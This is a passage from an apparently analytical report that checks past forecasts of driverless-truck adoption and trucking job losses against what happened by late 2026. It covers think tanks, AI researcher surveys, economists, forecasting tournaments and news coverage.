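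Someone who gave fast adoption a 10% chance would have expected 340,000 to 440,000 redundancies by 2030. This estimate leaves out the slower scenarios, which would cause hardly any by then. Treating the 4.4 million as a forecast in effect meant assuming that fast adoption was certain.

The Forum admitted that its scenarios might overstate job losses, because cheaper freight would increase demand. It cited American banks, which installed 400,000 cash machines and opened more branches while total employment stayed steady.

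The Forum's scenarios paired an early start with fast growth and a late start with slow growth. Driverless trucks arrived about five years before the Conservative date but were still very rare at the end of 2026. None of the four scenarios combined an early start with slow growth.

### How the "if" got lost

The Forum's own executive summary had already weakened the condition. The body of the report says that in the Regulated and Disruptive scenarios, driverless trucks would probably reduce the demand for drivers faster than a shortage of drivers would emerge. The summary repeats that sentence almost word for word but omits the scenarios, though its next sentence says that millions of jobs would be lost "if driverless trucks are deployed quickly".

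Trade journalists dropped what was left of the condition. Automotive Fleet's *Autonomous Trucks Could Kill Millions of Jobs by 2030* (2017) described the report as "projecting" that 50–70% of truck-driving jobs could become redundant by 2030. FreightWaves gave only the upper end, 70%. Both kept the word "could", which suggests some general uncertainty but doesn't tell readers that the figure assumes a particular, very fast roll-out.

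News coverage changed or omitted the timing of Goldman's estimate that job losses could peak at 25,000 a month in about 25 years. Ausick (2017), in *How Many Jobs Will Self-Driving Trucks Eliminate?*, wrote that the change would come slowly "over the next decade or so" and that jobs could disappear at 25,000 a month, which put the peak about 15 years earlier than Goldman had. CBS News' *How Self-Driving Technology Could Cost Jobs* gave the monthly figure without the 25 years.

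The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published a table headed *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs*. The heading kept Goldman's 25-year figure but attributed all the losses to trucking, although Goldman had included bus and taxi drivers. It also described the losses as "starting" in 25 years, whereas Goldman expected them to peak then. The table lists the White House job counts but no yearly losses.

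### What the fast scenarios would require by 2030

At the end of 2026, the Forum's 2030 deadline is four years away. We can estimate how fast the American fleet would have to grow to meet it if we know the fleet's starting size, how many jobs it would have to replace and how many drivers each truck replaces.

The starting fleet is 200 trucks, assuming that Aurora meets its target for the end of 2026. Other developers' highway trucks still have people on board who must take over when needed.

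The Forum counted about 2.4 million American heavy-truck drivers in 2015, and the fast scenarios leave 0.9 to 1.3 million jobs in 2030. Driverless trucks would therefore have to replace 1.1 to 1.5 million drivers, and more if freight grew as the Forum expected.

Aurora's plans imply that each truck would drive almost 200,000 miles a year. The Forum's average driver covers about 77,000, so each driverless truck would do the work of about 2.6 drivers.

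Dividing 1.1 to 1.5 million drivers by 2.6 gives about 420,000 to 580,000 trucks, or roughly 500,000. The yearly growth needed is the fourth root of the total growth, because there are four years:

(500,000 / 200)^(1/4) = 2,500^(1/4) ≈ 7.1

The fleet would have to grow about sevenfold every year. The table compares that growth with the 1,000 trucks a year that Roush, which installs Aurora's equipment, was aiming to build.

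| End of year | Fleet needed for the fast scenarios | Fleet at Roush's planned rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 200 | 200 |
| 2027 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| 2028 | 10,000 | 2,200 |
| 2029 | 71,000 | 3,200 |
| 2030 | 500,000 | 4,200 |

The two paths are close in 2027, so one good year of growth could be misleading. By 2030, Roush's rate would provide less than 1% of the trucks needed. The fast path would need about 430,000 new driverless trucks that year, while US sales of heavy trucks of all kinds reach only about 250,000 in a good year.

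The scenarios remain unrealistic under different assumptions. If the fleet started at 1,000 trucks and needed to reach only 420,000, it would still have to grow 4.5-fold a year. If each truck replaced just one driver, the fleet would have to grow at least 8.6-fold a year. The Regulated scenario does not formally begin until 2028, but its projected job losses for 2030 are already unattainable.

The peak that Groshen and colleagues estimated is much easier to reach. Even if all 100,000 jobs lost each year were truck drivers' jobs, replacing those drivers would take about 38,000 new driverless trucks a year. Production could reach that level by 2045 if it grew by about 22% a year from 1,000 trucks in 2027. Growth would have to continue for 18 years, but a new industry can achieve such growth.

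### Which ranges were useful?

The table checks each forecast against both dates for regular paid driverless service.

| Forecast | Dates for driverless highway trucks | Includes April 2025? | Includes July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, 2014 | 2018–2024, for three-quarters of respondents | No | No |
| PwC, 2015 | 2020–2025 | Yes | No |
| ERTRAC, 2015 | About 2022 | No | No |
| International Transport Forum, 2015 | Before 2030 | Yes | Yes |
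| Frisoni and colleagues, 2016 | Not before about 2035 | No | No |
| McKinsey chart, 2016 | About 2023–2040 | Yes | Yes |
| McKinsey, 2018 | 2025–2027 | Yes | Yes |

McKinsey's 2018 range was the most informative. It covered only three years, and McKinsey published it more than six years before Aurora's launch, while TuSimple was still talking about driverless trucks in limited areas by 2020. McKinsey's 2016 chart was much vaguer. Its 17-year range gives a carrier little help in deciding what to buy, but it did rule out the dates that Otto and Starsky were about to promise.

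The forecast "before 2030" was safe but gave almost no indication of when in the next 15 years to expect the trucks. Frisoni and colleagues' date was roughly ten years too late, about as far off as the start-ups' dates, which were too early.

The Forum's 2017 scenarios ranged from driverless trucks arriving in 2021 to never arriving, so the outcome was bound to fall within that range. Such a wide range was reasonable for a report meant to help governments prepare for several possibilities, but it didn't indicate which to expect.

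The job forecasts by Goldman and by Groshen and colleagues can't be judged yet because their peak dates are at least 14 years away. They were still informative in 2017 and 2018 because they implied that large losses would not come in the 2020s, which has been true so far.

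## What did academics, AI researchers and forecasting tournaments predict?

Academics were mostly right that driverless trucks would spread slowly, but few named a year for the first service. The best-known date, 2027, came from a 2016 survey in which AI researchers estimated when machines could do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than a person, not when carriers would use them. The organisers of forecasting tournaments collected probabilities, but their questions were mostly about cars and covered less than a year.

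### The AI researchers' date

The 2027 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21%) answered. About 82% of the respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry. They count as outside commentators here, although they knew the methods behind self-driving software better than most outsiders.

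Truck driving was one of four occupations on the questionnaire. Only about 97 people received the occupation questions, based on figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. They estimated when someone could build machines that did the whole job better and more cheaply than human workers. The questionnaire for a later round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so a respondent who expected carriers to take 20 years to buy the trucks should have left those years out of the estimate.

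The year 2027 is an average of a particular kind. Some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. From each person's three answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, F(t), showing the probability that the event would have happened by year t. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

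F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date, 2027, is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so the researchers thought the event was as likely to come after that year as before it.

The AI researchers surveyed agreed far more about trucks than about other jobs. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10.2 years from 2016, those from North America 10.6 and those from Europe 13.2, a range of only 2026 to 2029. For the automation of all jobs, the Asian and North American medians were 64 years apart. The agreement about trucks doesn't make the date more reliable, since everyone in the field had seen the same demonstrations of self-driving cars. The medians also don't show how uncertain individual respondents were, as each had to spread their probabilities over many years.

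The score depends on how much of the job has to be automated. If driving on some highways is enough, the forecast was 11 years and paid service began after nine, a slip of about −2 years and a stretch of 0.8. That is one of the better results of the period, and the researchers made the forecast while Otto was talking about a couple of years. But the question was about the whole occupation. In December 2026 no driverless truck could load freight, deal with customers and drive mountain roads in snow, and Aurora was still losing far more than it earned. Automation of the whole job is very unlikely by the end of 2027.

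Feasibility is also hard to date. A launch proves that the technology was feasible by then, but it could have been feasible earlier. Even without a launch by 2027, a defender of that date could say that a better-funded company could have built the machine. Forecasts of paid service or fleet size don't allow this defense.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, the Berkeley research group behind the surveys, ran two more rounds with almost the same questions. It reported receiving 738 responses in 2022, from 17% of the people it contacted. In October 2023 it contacted researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

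Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that both rounds predicted automated truck driving would arrive later than the 2016 survey had. Respondents in 2022 therefore expected to wait more than five years, but Aurora launched its driverless service in less than three. The newer forecasts were less accurate than the 2016 one about when the first service would launch, though they may well prove more accurate about when AI can do a truck driver's whole job.

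The researchers had good reason to become more cautious. By 2022, Starsky had closed, Uber had given up on trucks and several promised services had not appeared. The researchers also remained cautious about trucks through a year of remarkable progress elsewhere in AI. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and respondents moved their forecast for when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people from 2060 to 2047. Yet in one of the two versions of the question, the typical predicted wait for automated truck driving changed by only 0.14 years, which could easily be due to chance.

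Few other numbers from the later rounds concern trucks. HolonIQ's *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023) lists truck drivers at 90% within 50 years, the highest of its occupations, and retail salespeople at 80%. HolonIQ calls this "90% automation", but the 2022 respondents were estimating the chance that the job would become automatable, not the share of drivers machines would replace.

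### How labour economists counted the exposed drivers

Economists had started asking which jobs machines could do before any start-up promised a driverless truck. The usual starting point is *The Future of Employment* (2013) by Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. They worked in three steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they went through 70 occupations and labelled each one as automatable or not.
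2. They described every occupation by nine traits that make work hard to automate, such as the need for dexterity, originality or persuasion.
3. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable.

Frey and Osborne put heavy-truck drivers' probability of automation at 0.79, above their 0.7 threshold for high risk. Occupations above that threshold employed 47% of American workers, a figure that newspapers repeated widely.

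The 0.79 measures how closely truck driving resembled the jobs that the experts had called automatable, not the share of drivers who would lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne gave no firm date, writing only that jobs in the high-risk group could be automated over "perhaps a decade or two", which would be between 2023 and 2033. Like the AI researchers, they were forecasting what machines could do, and they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated.

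Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, objected to how people were using such figures. In *Truck-Driving Jobs: Are They Headed for Rapid Elimination?* (2020), they gave three reasons to expect smaller losses. Headline counts of truckers were too high because they included drivers of delivery vans and other light vehicles. Drivers also had duties besides driving, as carriers had pointed out, and somebody would still have to inspect the vehicles and secure the loads. Finally, Level 4 trucks could replace people only on long highway trips, which most truckers don't make. Gittleman and Monaco estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul jobs were at risk, about a quarter of the White House estimate of 2016.

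Viscelli's count of 294,000 is close to theirs, and his breakdown is more useful for judging what losing those jobs would mean. About 211,000 of the drivers hauled full loads in ordinary or refrigerated trailers, in a part of the industry known for low pay and high turnover. The other 83,000 or so drove between the terminals of parcel companies and of carriers that combine small shipments. Those were some of the best jobs in trucking, and many were unionised. They were also easy to automate, because the trucks already ran on regular schedules between company-owned depots.

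The effect on drivers also depends on the business model. If carriers adopted hub-to-hub trucking, local work would grow as long-distance work shrank. Viscelli worried about the quality of the new jobs, since port drivers and other short-haul drivers often work as contractors and earn little. If human drivers led platoons of driverless trucks instead, some long-distance drivers would keep their jobs and fewer new local jobs would appear. The total number of jobs therefore might not fall, even if many drivers became worse off.

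Weather limits the exposure further. University of Michigan researchers used shipment data to estimate how many hours of long-haul driving automation would affect, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. They estimated about 10% if the trucks could work only in Sun Belt states such as Florida, Texas and Arizona, and up to 94% if they could work everywhere in all weather. Applying the 10% to Viscelli's count gives about 29,000 jobs, a rough ceiling if the trucks stay on the routes of 2026, no matter how many are built.

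These estimates are more credible than the larger ones because they are based on which tasks and trips the trucks could handle. They agree partly because they share assumptions, so they don't independently confirm each other. They also cover how many jobs could be lost, but not when. Gittleman and Monaco doubted that the jobs would be eliminated rapidly, and so far they have been right.

In a July 2020 research brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, John Leonard, David Mindell and Erik Stayton expected that systems with no safety driver on board would take at least a decade to spread over large areas, according to Automotive Fleet's *MIT* (2020). They thought the change would begin in places with good weather and suitable roads, and that it would not affect truck-driving jobs widely in the short term.

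The brief was right about where driverless service would begin. Its forecast that wide use would take "at least a decade" would be wrong only if driverless vehicles were in wide use before July 2030. Trucks almost certainly won't be, since even at the production rate planned in 2026 there would be only a few thousand driverless trucks by then. But the forecast would be just as correct if wide use took 50 years, and it was of little help to a carrier that wanted to know when the first trucks would be for hire.

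### Engineers who named dates

Steven Shladover, who had worked on automated roads and vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, for decades, gave the latest date for full automation of any prominent engineer. He wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that vehicles able to drive themselves in every situation "will not be here until 2075". He said they could come sooner, but not by much.

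Shladover argued that an automated system has to be at least as safe as human drivers, who in the United States have a fatal crash about once in every 3 million hours of driving and an injury crash about once in every 65,000 hours. Ordinary software fails far more often than that, so designers would have to find ways to make the system's software much more dependable, and then show that they had succeeded.

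Aurora's record shows how hard that second task is. Its trucks had covered 440,000 driverless miles by June 2026, or about 7,300 hours at 60 miles an hour. That is roughly a ninth of the time between injury crashes for human drivers and 1/400 of the time between fatal ones. A system as safe as a human driver would be expected to have a clean record over so few hours, but a considerably more dangerous system could easily have one too. Aurora launched anyway, because Texas did not require statistical proof and the company relied on a safety case. Shladover was right about the difficulty, but it did not hold back a first service on a few highways.

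His 2075 date is for Level 5, so it can't be scored against any of the five events. People who quoted it as a forecast for driverless vehicles in general made him look more pessimistic than he was.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made the most accountable predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most use one of two forms. "NET 2028" means something will happen no earlier than 2028, and "BY 2031" means it will happen by then.

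None of the self-driving forecasts is about trucks, but they show how accurately a careful sceptic predicted the same technology. The table compares the main ones with what happened, using his verdicts where he gives them in his mid-2026 tally, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Event in the United States | Brooks's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and other limits | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020, so he was about three months too pessimistic if the suburbs count |
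| Such taxis in 10 major cities | Not before 2025 | Right; Waymo served five in 2025 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | Brooks already counts it as right |
| Driverless taxis that go between any two points in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Disputed; Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 |
| A major city closes a sizeable area to human drivers | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | The first date looks safe and the second is, in his words, "in grave danger" |

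The prediction in the fourth row is Brooks's worst on an ordinary reading, because the service began seven and a half years before his earliest date. He generally responds to such cases by arguing that the companies did not deliver what they had promised. He points out that Waymo relies on customer agents, on remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and on gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open.

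That is a fair description of the service, but it is a weak defence of the date. Brooks's original word was "driverless", which most people would use for a taxi with nobody in the front seats. He also accepted this looser meaning when he checked the forecast about 50 cities and agreed to count "Waymo style services", so he should apply it even where it counts against him. His stricter test would also disqualify some trucks, possibly including Torc's, because Torc planned to have remote workers interpret a police officer's signals.

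Brooks was too optimistic about several other things. He expected a city to close streets to human drivers by 2031, but by 2026 he knew of none, "except perhaps Singapore", that had even thought about it. He wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. They made up less than 8.5% in 2025, and he now thinks the date was probably "wildly optimistic". He also wrongly forecast that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026.

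Brooks's score benefits from his "no earlier than" dates, which can be wrong only if the event comes early. He now considers his dates for people on Mars far too hopeful, but still expects to mark them "not wrong". In mid-2026 he also marked several predictions for 2027 and 2028 ahead of time, almost all in his own favour. Those calls are reasonable, because Waymo would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50 cities. But a forecaster could get an even better record by giving very late dates for every invention, so his most informative successes are the ones where others were promising the opposite. In 2018, many companies were promising robotaxis in dozens of cities within a few years.

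### What the crowd forecast

Forecasting tournaments avoid many of these problems. Their questions have a deadline and a clear test, and participants give probabilities, which they can revise, and are all scored. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, ran two tournaments on new vehicle technology with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

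The first tournament ran from April 2016 through the end of that year and attracted 1,530 forecasters, who made over 9,500 forecasts on 13 questions. According to the Mack Institute's *What We Learned, and What's Next, In Our Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge*, four questions were about automated vehicles, and three of them had outcomes that suggested quick progress. The exception was whether Google would announce public testing of its fully autonomous vehicles before 2017. It did so in April 2017.

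The second tournament ran from July 2017 to August 2018, with nearly 1,600 forecasters and 17 questions. Eight of the questions were about automated vehicles, and *Good Judgment "Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations" Challenge*, by Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde, describes how the crowd's view of each changed.

| Question | The crowd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will Uber settle or lose Waymo's trade-secrets case before July 2018? | About 75% yes for most of the period | Yes, in February |
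| Will the US president sign a law allowing more exemptions for automated vehicles before 2018? | About 70% no at first, then higher | No |
| How many copies of Baidu's open driving software will developers have made on GitHub by 30 March 2018? | Divided until early March | 2,001 to 3,000 |
| Will Waymo open a driverless service to the public before July 2018? | 75% yes, falling to 15% | Yes, in March |
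| Will General Motors test an automated vehicle in New York City before April 2018? | 70% yes, falling to zero | No |
| How many accidents involving automated vehicles will California record in the first half of 2018? | Up to 90% on fewer than 10, later between 10 and 29 | 26 |
| Will Audi sell a car with its Level 3 traffic-jam system before 20 July 2018? | Never above about 20% yes | No |
| How many manufacturers will have California permits for driverless testing on 1 July 2018? | About 70% on one to three at first | None |

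The crowd's final forecasts were on the right side of every question except the one about Waymo. Its early forecasts were often on the wrong side, usually because they were too optimistic. Kapoor and colleagues found that forecasters were optimistic through the first half of the period on six of the eight questions, and became more pessimistic later on five of those six. When General Motors said it would test in New York, most forecasters believed it, but the deadline approached with no test. Start-ups' announcements about trucks misled people in the same way, but the tournament forecasters could correct themselves within weeks.

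The result of the Waymo question depended on its wording. The organisers counted rides for members of Waymo's Early Rider programme, a group of approved volunteers, and allowed a company employee in the car as long as that person wasn't in the driver's seat. By that test, the service opened in March 2018. A service open to any member of the public arrived in October 2020, more than two years after the deadline. Forecasters who said no were wrong under the organisers' test, although the service most people would have understood the question to mean had not opened in time.

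Good Judgment's scoring makes the cost of that miss clear. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. For a question with two possible answers and a probability p on the correct one, the score is:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − p)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The crowd's 15% on Waymo scores 2 × 0.85² ≈ 1.45, while the 75% it had given in November scores 0.125. Over the whole tournament, the ten best forecasters scored between 0.13 and 0.36, and the median scores on the questions they answered were between 0.34 and 0.43.

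Some of that difference was skill. Three of the ten best forecasters had also been in the top ten in 2016, which would be very unlikely if the ranking were mostly luck. People outside the car industry could take part, so the result suggests that practised outsiders can forecast near-term events in the industry well.

It does not show that they could have forecast driverless trucks. None of the eight questions in the second tournament was about trucks. The closest was about the lawsuit between Waymo and Uber, which grew out of Uber's purchase of Otto. The questions also covered short periods, from about ten weeks to just under a year. A forecaster can do well over such a period by noticing that a company hasn't applied for a permit or that a bill is stuck in Congress. When the tournament closed in August 2018, Aurora's first driverless load was still more than six and a half years away, and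 nobody could have predicted its date from permits or bills.

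## What did newspapers, magazines and essayists tell the public?

General newspapers and magazines were often roughly right about when driverless trucks would first appear, but wrong about how soon drivers would lose their jobs. Most of the dates they printed came from companies, banks or analysts. The job numbers were usually counts of people who drove trucks, which writers repeated until they read like forecasts of layoffs.

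### From an essay to *Rolling Stone*

One of the first widely read warnings was *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck*, an essay by Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not. BIEN, a network of basic-income advocates, dates the essay to 14 May 2015, nine days after Freightliner showed its Inspiration Truck. Santens took that truck as proof that self-driving trucks had arrived, but it needed a driver ready to take over, and he himself reported that Daimler planned about ten years of testing.

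Santens took his timing from forecasts about cars. Morgan Stanley expected fully autonomous cars by 2022 and mass adoption by 2026. After adding other estimates, he expected "massive disruption" to start between 2020 and 2030. He thought self-driving trucks would come sooner than self-driving cars because the trucks only had to drive themselves on highways. He quoted Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's self-driving car project and now runs Aurora, as saying that Google's cars had more accidents per mile on city streets than on freeways. But accidents per mile don't measure how bad a highway crash can be when the vehicle weighs forty tons. Driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020, more than four years before Aurora's first driverless loads.

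Santens also expected the roads of 2025 to be "full of machine drivers instead of human drivers". In October 2025, Aurora had five trucks in regular driverless service.

In 2016 the story moved into large newspapers. The Guardian asked in a June headline what the future held for America's 3.5 million truckers, but a question can't be scored as a prediction. On 25 September the Los Angeles Times warned that robots could replace 1.7 million truckers in the next decade. Al Goodhall, a driver who wrote for a Canadian trade site, was unsure whether to believe it. "It is all just talk, isn't it? Or is it?" Goodhall wrote in *Beware the robo truckers*.

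*Robots Could Replace 1.7 Million American Truckers in the Next Decade*, reprinted in Transport Topics, a newspaper published by the carriers' lobby, is milder than its headline. It gives 1.7 million as the number of truckers in the country, and nobody quoted in it predicts that all of them will lose their jobs. It reports that "analysts and industry executives" thought trucks without human hands at the wheel could be on American roads within a decade. They were right, since Aurora's service began 8.6 years later. The executives it named were less accurate about the near future. Lior Ron of Otto thought a driver could be asleep in the back within a few years, and Peloton's chief executive expected platoons on American roads within a year.

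The article began with Scott Spindola, a 44-year-old who hauled containers from the Port of Long Beach and whose truck might not need a driver in ten years. Ten years later, in September 2026, nobody could yet haul a paid driverless load from the port.

In February 2017 MIT Technology Review put self-driving trucks on its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. The magazine predicted that they would "soon barrel onto highways near you" and would be available in 5 to 10 years. China Daily's *Top 10 breakthrough technologies in 2017* (2017) repeated that estimate in August. The range, from early 2022 to early 2027, includes both Aurora's launch in April 2025 and July 2026. The wait for Aurora's launch was 1.6 times the 5-year estimate and 0.8 times the 10-year one. This forecast was much better than Starsky's promise, made the same month, to take drivers out of some trucks by December.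 However, the "highways near you" turned out to be only a few southern interstates.

The magazine may have taken its range of five to ten years from others. FreightWaves attributed the same range to an analyst at Navigant Research, a consultancy, in a piece that also drew on the magazine's article. Volvo's Torbjörn Holmström also gave that range in May.

Other magazines relied on Otto. In early 2017, Scientific American's *Driverless Big Rigs Nearly Road Ready* drew on a trade show talk in Barcelona by Anthony Levandowski, Otto's co-founder. The year before, the same magazine had published Steven Shladover's argument that vehicles able to drive anywhere were almost sixty years away. In April 2017, Fortune published *The Scariest Chart About Autonomous Driving*, in which VanderMey and Rapp (2017) mapped the places that depended most on trucking. Joplin, Missouri, ranked first, with 5.6% of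 its workers driving trucks. They called the threat of losing those jobs over the next decade "real". Their only evidence was Otto's beer run, which they described as the first fully automated delivery, although a person had driven the truck at both ends.

Rolling Stone published the gloomiest of the well-known pieces on 2 January 2018 under the title *Death of the American Trucker*. The Teamsters, who wanted a trained person in every truck, reposted it on their website. Dickinson (2018), in *Teamsters Union Perspective on Automation Featured in Rolling Stone*, gave two dated numbers for lost jobs:

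- about 1 million by 2025, from a scenario by the International Transport Forum
- nearly 1.5 million by 2027, from the McKinsey Global Institute

Dickinson's text was more careful than its title. He called the first number a scenario and the second a possibility, and he acknowledged that full automation "might take decades". But he concluded that nothing was likely to stop truckers from becoming "the new coal miners". The first deadline has passed without those job losses. Meeting the second would require almost 1.5 million jobs to disappear during 2027.

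Dickinson's sources show that a reporter could easily find an insider for either side. Dan Murray, a vice president of ATRI, the carriers' research institute, had watched the beer run and told Dickinson the technology was "almost ready for prime time". But ATRI's study had put driverless trucks a long way off. An unnamed software engineer at Daimler said drivers would have to "adapt or die", and FreightWaves responded by quoting the doubts of another Daimler engineer, Derek Rotz.

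Louis Pribble, a 52-year-old driver whom Dickinson met at an Oregon truck stop, may have made the most accurate forecast in the article. "I'd like to see that driverless truck put chains on," he said, and he expected to be retired, or dead, before robots took his job. Nearly nine years later, driverless trucks still could not handle mountain roads in snow.

### Andrew Yang's campaign

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of a basic income, and truck drivers were one of his main examples of workers threatened by automation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Self-driving trucks in US offer window into where machines may replace humans*, from November 2018, called his warning "premature – or prescient". In March 2019 he rode along with a trucker to publicise the warning, as CDLLife, a site for drivers, reported. By May he was telling voters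 that at least 3 million truck drivers could lose their jobs if the country did nothing, according to Axios' *Andrew Yang promises to protect American trucking industry from automation* (2019). In a November 2019 New York Times op-ed, quoted by Heavy Duty Trucking, he wrote that self-driving trucks would be "terrible for millions of truck drivers".

Yang predicted the timing of driverless trucks better than the scale of their effects. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in early 2019 that automated trucks would begin taking shifts from human drivers within six to ten years, according to *Dem 2020 Hopeful Warns Driverless Trucks Will Lead to ‘Outbreak Of Violence’* in The Western Journal, a conservative site. Aurora hauled its first driverless loads a little over six years later. Yang gave no date for the loss of millions of jobs, so that prediction can't be judged late. But he also predicted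 suicides and violence, which depended on drivers losing work quickly and in large numbers. At the end of 2026 there were at most a few hundred driverless highway trucks.

The table scores the main forecasts, using April 2025 as the start of paid service. Using July 2026 instead would make VentureBeat's slip 15 months longer but would not change any other result for that event.

| Source and date | Forecast | Event | Position in December 2026 |
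|---|---|---|---|
| Santens, May 2015 | Massive disruption starting between 2020 and 2030 | Paid service | Right if a first service counts as the start |
| Same | Roads full of machine drivers in a decade | Fleets of thousands | Missed |
| Los Angeles Times, September 2016 | Trucks without human hands at the wheel within a decade | Paid service | Right |
| Same, headline | 1.7 million truckers could be replaced within a decade | Loss of jobs | Did not happen |
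| MIT Technology Review, February 2017 | 5 to 10 years | Paid service | Right |
| VanderMey and Rapp, April 2017 | Real threat to jobs over the next decade | Loss of jobs | Open until April 2027, with no sign of it |
| VentureBeat, 2017 | Level 4 vehicles by 2020 or sooner | Paid service | Slip of at least 4.3 years |
| Dickinson, January 2018 | A scenario with 1 million jobs lost by 2025 | Loss of jobs | Did not happen |
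| Yang, early 2019 | Trucks start taking shifts in 6 to 10 years | Paid service | Right |
| Yang, May 2019 | At least 3 million drivers could lose their jobs | Loss of jobs | No date given |

### Where the famous numbers came from

Santens credited his figure of 3.5 million drivers to the American Trucking Associations. The labour economists Gittleman and Monaco traced such counts to a federal job category that is much broader than long-haul trucking. Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs* explains that the category also includes people who drive delivery vans and people who sell goods from their vehicles. The category had about 3 million employees in 2016, of whom 1.7 million drove heavy trucks. That count leaves out self-employed drivers, who probably account for much of the difference between 3 million and 3.5 million.

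Gittleman and Monaco (2019) told general readers in *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete* that about a quarter of heavy trucks made trips of more than 200 miles, which put some 450,000 drivers at risk. That is a little higher than the estimate in their academic paper, but still about one-eighth of 3.5 million. The trade press made mistakes too. In its reply to Rolling Stone, FreightWaves described the 1.7 million as long-haul drivers, when the number covers all heavy-truck drivers.

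In September 2016, the Los Angeles Times gave the number of truckers as 1.7 million. Dickinson later credited the White House with the finding that automation threatened every heavy-trucking job, "1.7 million in all", but that was only the top of the White House range. The newspaper can't have taken its number from the White House report, which came out on 20 December, but both figures go back to the number of people employed. Applying McKinsey's "85 percent automation" to 1.7 million drivers gives about 1.45 million, close to the other number in Dickinson's article. Two or three alarming figures in the same article can therefore rest on one count of drivers.

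By the spring of 2017, a count of drivers had become a prediction of job losses. In *Why Robots Might Soon Replace Truck Drivers*, an article on a local newspaper's jobs site, Jones (2017) wrote that there were 3.5 million truck drivers and that "forecasts" had 1.7 million of them out of work within ten years. The 1.7 million was the total number of heavy-truck drivers, and the 3.5 million also included van drivers, but readers would conclude that about half of all truckers were expected to lose their jobs.

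Scholars sometimes did the same. Levy (2021), in a draft about automation in trucking, kept the White House's phrase "threatened or substantially altered" but called the estimate a forecast. The draft also presented Goldman Sachs's figure of 300,000 lost jobs a year as if all of those jobs were in trucking.

Santens wrote that 5.2 million people worked in the trucking industry in jobs other than driving, then argued that motels and restaurants along the highways would suffer as well. CDLLife's account of Yang's truck ride used nearly the same number, 5 million, for a different group, the people who work at truck stops and motels.

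Yang and Dickinson also said that truck driving was the most common job in 29 states. The figure came from an NPR analysis of census data, and Santens's essay opens with an NPR map. Truck driving ranked first in so many states partly because the census grouped all truck and delivery drivers together but split other work, such as teaching, into several jobs.

In these cases, general writers rarely made their own forecasts. They chose which company, bank or official figure to print, and the more alarming version of a number usually spread more widely.

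### A columnist more bullish than the experts

VentureBeat (2017) went further than the newspapers by disagreeing with the experts directly. Its columnist had read the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, whose average respondent gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming truck drivers by 2027. The columnist took this as a forecast for self-driving cars and trucks and called it "ridiculous", because the major carmakers were already talking about having Level 4 cars on the road by 2020 or sooner. The columnist also cited tests of General Motors' Bolt in several cities.

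The column got basic facts about the survey wrong. It credited the survey to Cornell University, which only hosted the website where the researchers had posted their paper. It also put the number of experts at 1,634, which was how many the researchers had contacted; a fifth of them answered.

The column's date was not absurd for cars, given Waymo's taxis near Phoenix. But the survey question was about trucks, and regular paid driverless trucking began more than four years after the end of 2020. Judged against that first service, the researchers' date was only about two years off. The columnist, an outsider, was further off because he or she trusted the manufacturers' announcements over a survey of people who had no product to launch.

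### Did the tone change in 2018 and 2019?

Expediters Online's *The Robot Trucks are Coming! (Or, Are They?)* argued in 2019 that the stories of doom had stopped. Its writer had typed "self-driving trucks eliminate trucking jobs" into Google News and compared the dates of the headlines:

| Date | Headline | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | *Death of the American Trucker* | Rolling Stone |
| September 2018 | *Highest-Paid Truck Drivers May Be Replaced by Autonomous Vehicles* | Fox Business |
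| December 2018 | *Could Driverless Vehicles Spell the End of the Road for Truck Drivers* | PBS |
| January 2019 | *Myth busting: Robots Won’t Replace Truck Drivers* | Trucks.com |
| April 2019 | *... the future of CDL drivers is brighter than you think* | Baltimore Post-Examiner |

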